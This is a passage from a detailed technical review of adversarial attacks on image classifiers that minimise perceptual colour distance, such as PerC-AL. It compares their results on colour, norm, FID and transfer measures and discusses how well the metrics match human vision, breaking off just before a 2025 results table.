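DDN shrinks a perturbation by multiplying every change by the same factor, whereas PerC-AL's colour step mostly undoes the changes that contribute most to $C_2$ and leaves the others nearly as they were. Starting with a classification step also helps PerC-AL avoid one of the points where the distance formula is hard to differentiate. By the time it needs the gradient of $C_2$, the picture as a whole differs from the original, although individual pixels may still be unchanged.

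Rounding matters because an image file can't store fractions of a level. A picture that fools the network before it is saved might not fool it afterwards. By rounding during the attack, PerC-AL tests the picture that the file will contain.

### Colour distances on 1,000 photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 pictures released for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The pictures are compatible with ImageNet's classes. The network was Inception v3, which takes much larger images than the networks in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the averages for targeted attacks with $\kappa = 0$, which succeed if the target class scores higher than every other class by any margin.

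| Attack | Budget | L2 | L∞ | $C_2$ | $C_2$ ÷ 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | varies | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.06 |
| C&W | 3 × 100 | 1.32 | 8.84 | 159.85 | 0.53 |
| C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| PerC-C&W | 3 × 100 | 2.77 | 14.29 | 150.44 | 0.50 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.00 | 7.84 | 136.11 | 0.46 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
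| PerC-AL | 100 | 1.30 | 11.98 | 69.49 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

The L2 and L∞ columns must use different scales, because on a common scale the L2 norm of a perturbation can't be smaller than its L∞ norm. The L2 figures fit pixel values from 0 to 1, and the L∞ figures fit values from 0 to 255. The last column gives the typical colour difference per pixel.

Every attack fooled the network on every picture, so the attacks differ only in their perturbations. At 1,000 iterations, PerC-AL's colour distance is about half of DDN's, although its L2 norm is 38% larger and its largest single change is more than twice as large. The ratio between the two colour distances is almost the same at 100 and 300 iterations. PerC-C&W needs many more iterations to show a similar benefit. With 3 × 100 iterations, its colour distance is only 6% lower than C&W's, and its L2 norm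 is more than twice as large. With 9 × 1,000 iterations, its colour distance is 41% lower than C&W's. PerC-AL's colour distance after 100 iterations is almost as low as PerC-C&W's after 9,000.

An attack's ranking can reverse depending on the measure. Iterated FGSM has the smallest L∞ norm of all the attacks but by far the largest colour distance, while PerC-AL at 1,000 iterations has the largest L∞ norm and the smallest colour distance.

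The untargeted results are similar, with smaller perturbations throughout. At the largest budgets, $C_2$ is 26.62 for PerC-AL, 33.00 for PerC-C&W, 46.51 for DDN and 54.17 for C&W. Between 300 and 1,000 iterations, PerC-AL's L2 norm rises slightly and its largest change rises from 6.93 to 8.92 levels, but $C_2$ falls.

These comparisons show that the optimisation works, but they are weaker evidence about how visible the changes are, because the two PerC attacks minimise the same measure that Zhao and colleagues use for the comparison. Luo and colleagues' comparison had the same weakness. The errors in the colour code may also favour the PerC attacks. An attack that minimises a faulty measure will tend to make changes that the measure rates too low, whereas DDN has no such tendency. Correcting the code could narrow the gap, though nobody can tell by how much without knowing how large the errors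 were.

A colour difference below 1 is usually considered imperceptible, and the last column shows that the typical difference is already well below 1 for C&W and DDN. Part of a picture can differ by much more than the typical value, but many of these pictures may have had no visible perturbation to remove. Zhao and colleagues themselves see little advantage in their approach when the perturbations are this small.

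### Where the larger changes go

PerC-AL's perturbations are larger in RGB, but most of the changes are tiny. An L2 norm of 1.13 corresponds to 288 levels, which would change each of a picture's 268,203 values by a little over half a level if spread evenly. The largest change averages 17 levels, so a small number of values must change much more than the rest.

Colour determines which values these are. On the green square, 15 levels of blue add about as much to the colour difference as two levels of green, so the attack can change the blue channel a lot while barely changing the green channel.

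On grey, changing all three channels together can produce a smaller colour difference than changing one. Raising blue alone by one level on mid-grey (128, 128, 128) gives a $\Delta E_{00}$ of about 0.6, and lowering green alone by one level gives about 1.0. Raising red, green and blue by one level each has a larger L2 norm than either of these changes but gives only about 0.4, because the pixel stays grey and only its lightness changes.

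Minimising perceptual colour distance also lets the attack change smooth areas, which Luo and colleagues' attack avoids. Because $C_2$ doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels, a smooth area is as suitable as any other if its colour is saturated. On a plain green door, for example, the attack could change the blue values substantially while adding little to $C_2$.

### More confident mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks with confidence margins of 20 and 40. An attack succeeded only if the correct class trailed the leading wrong class by that margin.

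| Attack | $C_2$ at κ = 20 | $C_2$ at κ = 40 | Success at κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 375.74 | 576.06 | 99.9% |
| C&W | 159.00 | 241.92 | 100% |
| DDN | 150.68 | 238.37 | 98.1% |
| PerC-C&W | 90.86 | 136.22 | 100% |
| PerC-AL | 75.43 | 115.17 | 100% |

At a margin of 40, PerC-AL's colour distance is 52% below C&W's. The typical difference per pixel is 0.39 for PerC-AL and 0.81 for C&W, so C&W's is now close to the conventional limit of visibility, and many of its pixels probably exceed it. DDN's average may be slightly too low, since it leaves out the roughly 19 pictures on which the attack failed, and those may have been the hardest to attack.

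Zhao and colleagues print examples from all five attacks at this margin and judge that their own look more acceptable. The supplement adds two more sets. These examples are more useful evidence about visibility than the $C_2$ figures, because the reader can look at the pictures. But Zhao and colleagues selected the examples themselves, knew which attack had made each one, and report no test with other observers.

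### Compression, rounding and other networks

Zhao and colleagues then put the high-confidence pictures through JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each channel to fewer levels. Iterated FGSM's pictures still fooled the network most often. They attribute this to the attack changing every pixel, and note that its pictures also look worse. Among the other four attacks, one of the PerC attacks always did best. PerC-C&W beat C&W in every case, and PerC-AL consistently beat DDN. Raising the margin from 20 to 40 made the pictures more robust overall.

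A larger RGB change is more likely to survive bit-depth reduction. With 4 bits per channel, the remaining levels are 17 apart, so a change of one level survives about one time in 17, while a change of 17 levels always survives. The JPEG result is more surprising, because JPEG normally stores colour less precisely than brightness and might have been expected to do more damage to changes that rely on colour. Perhaps the PerC changes were large enough to make up for this.

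An adversarial picture made for one network sometimes fools another, which is called transfer. Transfer matters to an attacker who has no access to the network that will classify the picture. Zhao and colleagues tested untargeted pictures made for Inception v3 on three other networks, using only the 767 pictures whose originals all four networks classified correctly. The table gives the share that fooled each network at $\kappa = 40$.

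| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| C&W | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

Zhao and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that PerC approaches "outperform conventional Lp approaches in terms of robustness and transferability". That holds for C&W and mostly for DDN, but not for iterated FGSM, which they set aside because its perturbations are excessive. The gains are also small. On VGG-16, PerC-AL's 7.2% is about 55 pictures, compared with about 39 for C&W's 5.1%. On ResNet-152, PerC-AL only ties with DDN at both margins. PerC-C&W does better than C&W on every network at both margins, so the effect is fairly consistent in direction, but more than nine in ten PerC pictures still fail on any given other network.

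It is also unclear how much these gains depend on colour. PerC perturbations are larger in RGB when they only just have to fool the classifier, and iterated FGSM, which has the largest L2 norm among the high-budget attacks in that test, transfers best. Transfer and robustness may therefore increase with the size of the RGB change. Zhao and colleagues report $C_2$ but not the L2 norm for the high-confidence images, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. One could test this by enlarging C&W's perturbations to the same L2 norm as PerC-C&W's and comparing the two again. If they then transferred equally well, the benefit of perceptual colour distance would be that it makes larger changes less conspicuous, which is what Zhao and colleagues set out to achieve.

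### Adding a texture weight

Luo and colleagues' distance ignores colour, and Zhao and colleagues' distance ignores the surroundings, so it is natural to combine them. Zhao and colleagues try this by replacing the colour distance in PerC-AL with

$$\|(1 - \sigma) \cdot \Delta E_{00}(x, x')\|_2,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the picture varies around each pixel. To calculate it, they take the standard deviation in every 3 × 3 square, separately for each channel. They cut the highest 5% of the results down to a common ceiling and rescale everything to run from 0 to 1. A perfectly smooth area has a $\sigma$ of about 0, so a colour difference there counts in full. The busiest areas have a $\sigma$ of 1, so a colour difference there doesn't count at all.

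This weight avoids division by zero, but it varies quite differently from Luo and colleagues' sensitivity. With the ceiling set to 0.298, the standard deviation of the checkerboard, the table shows how large a change adds the same amount to the distance, relative to the change needed in the smooth patch with one slightly brighter pixel. The last column shows how tolerance would rise with the exponent of 0.6 from the masking experiments.

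| Local standard deviation | Luo and colleagues | Weight of 1 − σ | Exponent of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0094 (smooth patch) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.149 | 16 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.268 | 28 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.298 (checkerboard) | 32 | no limit | 7.9 |

Over most of the range, the new weight penalises colour changes more than the masking experiments suggest is necessary, but near the top it barely penalises them. Once $\sigma$ reaches 1, the attack could turn a pixel from green to magenta without adding to the distance, and the colour step would never undo the change. The clipping and rescaling also make each pixel's weight depend on the rest of the picture, so in a photograph of fog, the busiest 5% of pixels may be only faintly textured and still get a weight of zero.

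The formula also has three values of $\sigma$ for each pixel, one per channel, but only one $\Delta E_{00}$, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they combine them.

They show the result on a single picture at $\kappa = 40$. Compared with plain PerC-AL, the changes are weaker in smooth regions and stronger in busy ones, where they describe them as barely perceptible. They give no average distances or success rates for this variant and leave a fuller investigation to future work. The example suggests that the two ideas can work together in one attack, but one picture isn't enough to tell whether the combination generally looks better than either alone.

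### Smooth areas without much colour

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither their perturbations nor conventional RGB ones are well hidden in smooth regions with low saturation, such as a grey wall. Much of the difficulty comes from the colour-distance formula, which gives less weight to changes in vivid colours but not to changes in grey.

Rounding makes this worse because the smallest possible change to a mid-grey pixel's green value, one level, already gives a colour difference of about 1.0. The attacker can then only change fewer pixels, which weakens the attack.

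The texture weight can move changes away from a grey wall, but only if the picture has a busier area elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues hope to find techniques that make changes in smooth regions like the wall imperceptible or unnecessary. They also suggest defences, including training networks on PerC images and reducing bit depth in a perceptual colour space. Reducing it there would round away differences that people can't see, including large RGB differences that ordinary bit-depth reduction leaves in place.

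### A general attack on the same distance

Zhao and colleagues designed PerC-AL's alternating steps so that the attack would not need a weight. Rony and colleagues wanted one attack that would work efficiently with many distances, including perceptual colour distance. They criticise attacks like C&W, which add a weighted penalty, for being slow in practice, and attacks like DDN for being too closely tailored to one distance.

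Their attack uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for minimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit, to minimise the distance on the condition that the network gives a wrong answer. As in C&W, a weight balances the two goals, but C&W changes the weight only between complete runs, while this attack adjusts it during a run. The weight on fooling the network rises while the network still classifies the picture correctly. It falls once the network is wrong, so that the distance matters more. PerC-AL in effect switches between only fooling the network and only reducing the colour distance. The augmented Lagrangian attack moves gradually between these extremes, so each step can work towards both goals.

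Rony and colleagues compared the attack with leading attacks on three datasets and several networks. They report that it was consistently competitive and required similar or less computation. Because this claim covers all the distances they tested, it is stronger evidence of the attack's versatility than of any particular improvement over PerC-AL. It does suggest that an attacker can minimise perceptual colour distance efficiently without a procedure designed specifically for that distance.

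Colour distances from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Rony and colleagues tested on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 299 × 299 images. The same typical colour difference per pixel therefore gives a 25% lower $C_2$ in the smaller images. The change in size alone would reduce PerC-AL's average from 57.10 to about 43. Differences in the photographs, the networks or the colour code could change it further.

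## Where pixel-by-pixel colour difference departs from human vision

A low perceptual colour distance means that changes are hidden only if CIEDE2000 predicts what people see in a perturbed photograph. Colour scientists fitted the formula under quite different conditions. Wang and colleagues describe plain patches 4 degrees across on a 10-degree grey background, in standard daylight, with only a hairline between the two colours. On a screen with 40 pixels per degree, such a patch would be 160 pixels wide, more than half the width of the photographs that Zhao and colleagues attacked, whereas adversarial noise can change from one pixel to the next.

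People seldom see an adversarial image beside the original, so a gradual colour shift across the whole picture is hard to notice, and CIEDE2000 overestimates its visibility. Laidlaw and Feizi rely on this in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), where they recolour whole images instead of changing pixels separately.

In a smooth area, viewers compare neighbouring parts of the altered picture with each other. If one blotch shifts by 0.8 and the next shifts by 0.8 in the opposite direction, they differ by about 1.6. The formula compares each blotch only with its own original colour, so it understates the contrast between them.

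### Fine patterns in brightness and colour

Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which an observer detects a pattern. It varies with spatial frequency in different ways for brightness and colour. Mullen (1985), in *The contrast sensitivity of human colour vision*, measured it with red-green and blue-yellow gratings. She made each by superimposing two single-colour gratings, with the bright bars of one on the dark bars of the other, so that the pattern varied in colour with little or no variation in brightness. She corrected for the fringes that arise because the eye focuses different colours at different distances. She also matched the intensities of the two colours, and found that the right match changed with spatial frequency.

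Mullen found that below 0.5 cycles per degree, people were more sensitive to the colour gratings than to a grating that varied only in brightness, but above 0.5 they were less sensitive to the colour gratings. Sensitivity to colour did not decline for very broad bars, even below 0.1 cycles per degree, but observers could not see colour patterns finer than 11 or 12 cycles per degree. McKeefry, Murray and Kulikowski (2001) also found that along every colour axis they tested, sensitivity fell as patterns got finer. Image compression exploits this, typically by storing colour at half the resolution of brightness, according to Purdue University's *Digital Image Processing I* (2004).

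At 40 pixels per degree, stripes one pixel wide have a spatial frequency of 20 cycles per degree and would blend together if they differed only in colour. Random colour noise contains patterns of every size, but only about a quarter of its variance is coarse enough to fall within Mullen's limit. CIEDE2000 therefore overstates the visibility of fine colour noise. From twice the distance, the share within the limit drops to 6 or 7%. If the viewer enlarges the picture fourfold, all of the noise falls within the limit.

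For broader patterns in brightness, the formula can err in the opposite direction and understate how visible they are. Suppose an attacker takes a plain mid-grey picture of 299 × 299 pixels and draws stripes ten pixels wide, raising red, green and blue by one level in every second stripe. The colour difference in those stripes is about 0.4, which is imperceptible by the usual guide. The whole picture has a perceptual colour distance ($C_2$) of about 80, between the averages for PerC-AL and C&W in targeted attacks. But the stripes have a spatial frequency of 2 cycles per degree and a contrast of about 0.8%, and Legge and Foley's observers detected a grating of that frequency at about 0.3%, so a practised observer on a good screen should be able to see them.

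The formula can also steer an attack towards the more visible of two changes. On mid-grey, it gives a smaller difference for raising all three channels by one level than for raising blue alone. But raising blue alone changes luminance only about a fourteenth as much, so it should be much harder to see as fine noise.

### Blurring the image before comparing colours

Two decades before the PerC attacks, *A spatial extension of CIELAB for digital color‐image reproduction* (Zhang and Wandell, 1997) proposed a remedy for part of this problem, called S-CIELAB. It splits each of the two images into a brightness channel, a red-green channel and a blue-yellow channel. It then blurs each channel by a different amount, with more blur for colour than for brightness, to remove detail that the eye would not resolve. It converts the blurred images to CIELAB and calculates the difference at each pixel. In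 a large uniform area the blur changes nothing, so the result is the same as with ordinary CIELAB.

The method assumes that pattern and colour can be handled separately, with a single filter for each channel. This assumption follows experiments such as those in *Appearance of colored patterns* (Poirson and Wandell, 1993), where observers adjusted a uniform patch until its colour matched the bars in a striped pattern. The patterns ranged from 1 to 8 cycles per degree, and the apparent colour of the bars changed with their width. Two colours that look vivid in broad stripes may look just lighter and darker in fine ones.

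Bouman (2025), in *Digital Image Processing*, notes that measures that blur images before comparing them are particularly important for halftones, the fine dots that printers use to imitate shades of grey. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels emits half as much light as a white screen, as does a uniform grey with a stored value of 188, so the two look identical from far enough away. Without blurring, CIEDE2000 gives a difference between them of about 65 at every black pixel and 15 at every white one.

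The same thing happens on a smaller scale with adversarial noise. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its typical size but leaves a shift shared by all 16 pixels unchanged. Perceptual colour distance is the same for both if the pixel differences are the same size, whereas S-CIELAB rates the shared shift as more visible.

An attack could minimise S-CIELAB, since a blur has a simple gradient, but the attacker would first have to assume a viewing distance. The attack would then tend to push the changes into the finest detail, which compression and resizing tend to remove, so the perturbation might be harder to see but less robust. S-CIELAB also does not model contrast masking, because it applies the same filters to a clear sky as to foliage.

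### A green door and a gravel path

Perceptual colour distance gives a change the same value in smooth and busy surroundings. This was reasonable for patches on plain grey, which had no pattern to mask a change. The formula overstates how visible a change is in gravel or foliage, because it does not account for contrast masking.

As a result, the two distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker raises blue by 15 levels on a smooth, saturated green door, where the standard deviation of blue values is 1 level, and lowers green by 15 levels in a mid-grey pixel on a gravel path, where the standard deviation of green values is 40.

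| | Blue raised on the green door | Green lowered in the gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Colour difference at the pixel | 0.48 | 11.6 |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance added | 15 | 0.375 |
| Pixels the attacker can change before $C_2$ exceeds 57.1 | about 14,000 | 24 |
| Pixels the attacker can change before perturbation sensitivity distance exceeds 70 | 4 | 186 |

The limits in the last two rows come from different kinds of images. PerC-AL's average on photographs is 57.1, and Luo and colleagues' limit for thumbnails is 70. The reversal does not depend on these limits, because Luo and colleagues' formula gives a value 40 times as large for the change to the door as for the change to the gravel, while the colour difference is 24 times as large for the gravel.

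Zhao and colleagues argue that attacks which hide changes in texture work poorly on smooth regions such as sky, ground and manufactured objects, which are common in everyday photographs. Perceptual colour distance allows changes to a smooth green door, but texture hides changes least there, so the attacker depends entirely on the colour formula being right.

Researchers could settle the question by adding noise of various strengths to pictures of smooth and textured surfaces, in both saturated colours and greys, and asking people to pick the altered picture from each pair. If people missed 15 levels of blue noise on the door, Luo and colleagues' formula would be too strict there, and if they missed 15 levels of green noise in the gravel, the colour formula would be too strict there. Both results are quite possible, since each method leaves out one reason why a change can be hard to see. The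 noise would also need to vary in coarseness, because fine blue noise might be invisible on a door where blue blotches stood out.

Without such a test, the evidence is better for the gravel than for the door. Laboratory experiments on masking support a higher tolerance for changes in the gravel, although they don't establish that 15 levels would be invisible. For the door, the evidence is a green square on which Zhao and colleagues could not see blue noise. The texture weight they later added to PerC-AL moves changes towards busy areas, but it can still leave some on the door.

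### Very different changes with the same score

An image's $C_2$ combines up to 89,401 pixel differences into a single number, so very different perturbations can produce the same score. PerC-AL's average of 57.10 in targeted attacks corresponds to a typical colour difference of only 0.19 per pixel, and C&W's 114.36 to 0.38.

| Pixels changed | Colour difference at each | $C_2$ | Sum with fourth powers |
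|---|---|---|---|
| all 89,401 | 0.19 | 57 | 3.3 |
| 3,260 | 1.0 | 57 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 57 | 18 |
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

The change in the first row could be an invisible haze. If the pixels in the third row form a 10 × 10 block, they make a mark that, by the usual guide, would be visible at a glance. The last row is roughly a black dot on light grey. $C_2$ understates how visible the block and the dot are.

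Raising the differences to a higher power gives large ones more weight. The last column shows the fourth root of the sum of the differences' fourth powers, which separates the four cases. With a very high power, however, the result depends almost entirely on the largest difference and hardly at all on how much of the picture has changed. No choice of power can distinguish 100 scattered pixels from a block of 100, but blurring the picture first can, because it shrinks isolated differences while preserving most of the difference in the middle of the block.

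Zhao and colleagues report the mean $C_2$ over 1,000 pictures for each attack but not the spread, so some pictures may have a $C_2$ far above the mean. They also report the largest change to a single RGB value but not the largest colour difference, which would have shown whether any pixel was likely to stand out.

### How well the formula predicts judgements of photographs

Wang and colleagues tested colour-difference formulas on whole photographs, using 30,000 pairs of pictures from 1,000 scenes. About a third of the pairs showed the same scene photographed with two different smartphones. In the rest, the researchers had changed the colours of one picture with editing software or phone filters, or had displayed it with the wrong colour settings.

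Ten men and ten women with normal colour vision rated every pair, producing 600,000 ratings over four months. They sat one metre from two calibrated screens in a dark room. Next to each pair they saw five reference pairs of greys, ranging from no difference to a large one, and they moved a slider to show how different the two photographs looked compared with the greys.

The researchers then compared each formula's results with the average ratings. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 if a formula puts the pairs in the same order as the observers did and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a different collection, TID2013, and covers three distortions: noise from rounding values, dithering with a limited set of colours, and coloured fringes.

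| Measure | Same photograph, recoloured | Same scene, different phones | Three distortions in TID2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CIELAB distance | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.714 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.821 | 0.563 | 0.703 |
| S-CIELAB | 0.819 | 0.522 | 0.764 |
| SSIM, on greyscale images | 0.549 | 0.044 | 0.776 |

CIEDE2000 does fairly well on recoloured photographs, but over all 30,000 pairs its correlation with the observers' ratings is only 0.686. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the observers into two groups of ten, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.864, so people's ratings matched one another much more closely than the formula matched them.

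Pictures from different phones are harder for the formula partly because they do not line up perfectly. Wang and colleagues discarded visibly misaligned pairs, but a shift too small to notice can still produce large differences between corresponding pixels. In a 299 × 299 picture, moving one vertical edge between black and white by a single pixel would give a $C_2$ of about 1,730, thirty times PerC-AL's average, which greatly overstates how visible the change is.

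The recoloured photographs are weak evidence about adversarial noise, because their colours change over large areas and the differences are mostly easy to see. The most common rating was about 3.5 CIELAB units, above the just noticeable difference of about 2.3 given by Wang and colleagues. S-CIELAB's blurring has little effect on such broad changes, which may be why it did no better than CIEDE2000.

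The three distortions from TID2013 look more like adversarial noise. S-CIELAB did better on them than CIEDE2000, as expected from Mullen's measurements, and CIEDE2000 did slightly worse than plain CIELAB distance. SSIM, which ignores colour, did better than either colour formula. However, none of these distortions comes from an attack, and a measure that rates visible damage well may not predict what people fail to notice.

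Wang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on their ratings and varied how much of the picture it could use at once. Its rank correlation rose from 0.769 with single pixels to 0.838 with windows of 11 × 11 pixels. They suggest that people do not judge colour differences pixel by pixel, although part of the gain may come from better handling of misaligned pairs.

### Suppressing noise in the colour channels

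In *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, Aksoy and Temizel (2019), unlike Zhao and colleagues, reduce noise in colour and accept more noise in brightness. They argue that changing red, green and blue separately creates distracting coloured specks, and that networks recognise objects mainly by shape and texture, which are present in brightness.

The method converts the noise from an existing attack to YUV, which has one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V). It multiplies the U and V noise by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, fades all the noise towards the edges of the picture, and converts the result back to RGB. If the original noise raises blue alone by 15 levels, then with $\alpha = 0$ the new noise raises red, green and blue by about 1.7 levels each. Because this weakens the attack, the method starts with stronger noise and reduces it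 to the smallest perturbation that still succeeds.

The tests used FGSM, C&W and MIM, a version of iterated FGSM that carries over part of each step into the next. Across three networks and 1,000 photographs, the L2 norm in RGB fell by 5.88% to 41.27%, averaging 22%. Reducing colour noise does not explain the whole drop, because the norm still fell by about 12% on average with $\alpha = 1$, which leaves the colour noise at full strength apart from the fading. For FGSM against Inception v3, $\alpha = 1$ gave the lowest norm, so suppressing colour noise increased it.

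Surprisingly, a simple adjustment can lower the L2 norm further even though C&W already minimises it. Aksoy and Temizel suggest that a search in RGB may miss better solutions in YUV. They also limited the number of iterations, so their C&W runs may have stopped before reaching the smallest norm. In any case, an L2 norm in RGB is poor evidence of what people see. Aksoy and Temizel judge from example pictures that the results look better and report no test with observers.

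In *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, Ho and Wookey (2020) assumed that changes in colour would be less noticeable than changes in brightness. When they removed the brightness part of FGSM's noise, the attack usually failed. They then allowed changes only at pixels where the attack raised one colour channel and lowered another, but this produced worse "rainbow snow" than ordinary FGSM. Finally, they changed only pixels whose three channels moved in the same direction, and only where the picture varied enough.

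Ho and Wookey's failed attempt does not contradict Mullen. Raising green and lowering blue by the same amount still changes brightness, as they acknowledge, because green contributes far more to luminance. The pictures were also only 32 pixels wide. When one is enlarged to 5 cm across and viewed from 60 cm away, its finest stripes have a spatial frequency of about 3 cycles per degree, which colour vision can resolve.

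Even their final version gave mixed results. They tested it on 100 pictures and judged the images themselves. Most of the ordinary FGSM images already looked unaltered. Of the few that did not, the new method improved some and worsened others, particularly those with too little detail to hide the changes.

### Limiting colour change in smooth areas

Bassett and colleagues combine a limit on CIELAB distance with a second limit that depends on the surroundings. They run a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, over the original picture, which gives each pixel a weight $w_i$ between 0 in a flat area and 1 at a strong edge. The change $\delta_i$ to each pixel in CIELAB must then satisfy

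$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \alpha w_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest change allowed anywhere. On the green door $w_i$ is close to zero, so the attack can change almost nothing, however small the colour difference would be. In the conflict between the two distances, this rule sides with Luo and colleagues.

A limit at every pixel also avoids the pooling problem, because the attack can't offset one conspicuous dot by leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. But it still allows visible patterns made of many small changes. The Sobel filter gives high weights to clean, straight edges, where an altered pixel can be easier to spot than in texture.

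They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3. With the colour limit alone, the attack succeeded on every picture. With the edge weights added, it succeeded on 91%, both when any wrong class counted and when the network had to label the picture "coffee mug". Only 3% of the pictures withstood both of these edge-weighted attacks. The edge weights therefore weakened the attack somewhat, but much less than Croce and Hein's limits weakened theirs.

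Two example pictures suggest what the edge weights add. In a photograph of a tank, Bassett and colleagues could see changed texture in the sky and on the tank's side when they used only the colour limit. In a photograph of a submarine, the colour limit left less visible damage in the sky than FGSM did, but they could still see it on close inspection until they added the edge weights, which moved the changes into the water. These are their own judgements. They used plain CIELAB distance, and CIEDE2000 might have done better in the sky.

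NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality, assessed all 100 pictures in place of human observers. The version with edge weights changed the predicted rating least. But NIMA rates each picture without comparing it with the original. Its rating might change very little even when a viewer would notice an altered patch, either because the patch hardly affects the picture's quality or because NIMA fails to detect it.

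## What other measures and human observers show

Zhao and colleagues judged PerC-AL mainly by perceptual colour distance, the quantity it minimises. Other researchers have since used PerC-AL as a baseline for their own attacks and scored it on measures it was not built for. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares it with C&W and with SSAH, the attack the paper introduces. This Luo is not the Luo who proposed perturbation sensitivity distance.

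### Confining changes to fine detail

SSAH works on a network's features, the numbers the network calculates from a picture just before it assigns a class, whereas most attacks work on the class scores. It processes pictures in batches, making each altered picture's features less like those of its original and more like those of the least similar picture in the batch.

A second term keeps the changes in fine detail. A wavelet transform splits the picture into one coarse part and three parts that hold fine detail in different directions. SSAH discards the fine parts and rebuilds a simplified picture, $\phi(x)$, from the coarse part alone. The low-frequency distance is the L1 norm of the difference between the two simplified pictures:

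$$D_{lf}(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1.$$

Luo, Lin and colleagues use the Haar wavelet, so their simplified picture is the original with each 2 × 2 block of pixels replaced by its average. Raising two pixels in a block by 40 levels and lowering the other two by 40 therefore adds nothing to the distance.

The result also depends on where the blocks fall. Suppose an attacker adds vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately 5 levels brighter and 5 levels darker than the original. If each stripe fills a column of blocks, the stripes contribute fully to the distance. If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel, every block is half brighter and half darker, and the distance is zero. A viewer would see the same stripes in both cases. At 40 pixels per degree, they have a spatial frequency of 10 cycles per degree, which people can resolve in brightness.

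The table shows results of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 using ImageNet photographs. FID is a measure based on a neural network's features.

| Attack | L2, as printed | L∞ | FID | Low-frequency distance | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 1.51 | 0.04 | 12.14 | 0.67 | 152.51 |
| PerC-AL | 4.35 | 0.12 | 11.56 | 1.59 | 90.62 |
| SSAH | 1.81 | 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.06 | 124.32 |

Each attack has the lowest score on the measure it minimises: C&W on L2, PerC-AL on colour distance and SSAH on low-frequency distance. SSAH also has the lowest L∞ and FID.

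On CIFAR-10 thumbnails, PerC-AL does worse than C&W on every measure of image change that Luo, Lin and colleagues report. Its L∞ norm is 0.18 against C&W's 0.06, and its FID is 9.58 against 8.23. They give no colour distances for CIFAR-10.

The settings put both older attacks at a disadvantage. Luo, Lin and colleagues ran C&W with a confidence margin of 40, which makes its perturbations larger. They started PerC-AL's colour steps at 0.5, which Zhao and colleagues used for targeted attacks, instead of the 0.1 used for untargeted ones. The larger starting value may partly explain why PerC-AL's colour distance was 90.62, more than three times the 26.62 in Zhao and colleagues' own untargeted test, although the networks and photographs also differed.

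The L2 figures make sense as squared norms but can't be ordinary norms. An attack that changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 can't exceed an L2 norm of 1.74, but the paper lists 1.90 for one such attack. If the figures are squared, PerC-AL's average norm on ImageNet is about 2.1.

### What FID measures

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures. It passes every picture through Inception v3 and records the features. It then summarises each set by the average of its features, $\mu$, and by their covariance, $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together:

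$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Researchers devised FID to judge programs that generate pictures from scratch, where no original exists, so it does not compare an altered picture with its own original. If someone shuffled a set of photographs so that each one took another's place, FID would be zero, even though every place now held a different photograph. A few badly speckled pictures among thousands of clean ones would also barely affect FID.

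Adversarial images raise a further problem for FID, because attackers design the perturbation to disturb a network's features. If some of that disturbance carries over from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, FID will rise whether or not anyone can see the change.

Luo, Lin and colleagues write that FID is generally consistent with human judgement, but they report no test with observers. Their results suggest that SSAH's lead on FID has little to do with fine detail and comes mostly from the way the attack changes the features. Without the low-frequency term, the attack's FID rises only from 3.90 to 4.63, still far below PerC-AL's 11.56.

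### PerC-AL as a baseline in 2025

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) borrows a procedure from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The attack mixes the original picture with random noise and then removes the noise in 1,000 steps. Without any other change, this would return the original, but at each step AdvAD uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the noise slightly, so that the classifier gets the final picture wrong. The adjustments shrink as the probability of the correct class falls, and a limit on them keeps every pixel value within 8 levels of the original.

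They tested AdvAD on the same 1,000 competition pictures that Zhao and colleagues used, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. They ran the other attacks using the published code with its default settings. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

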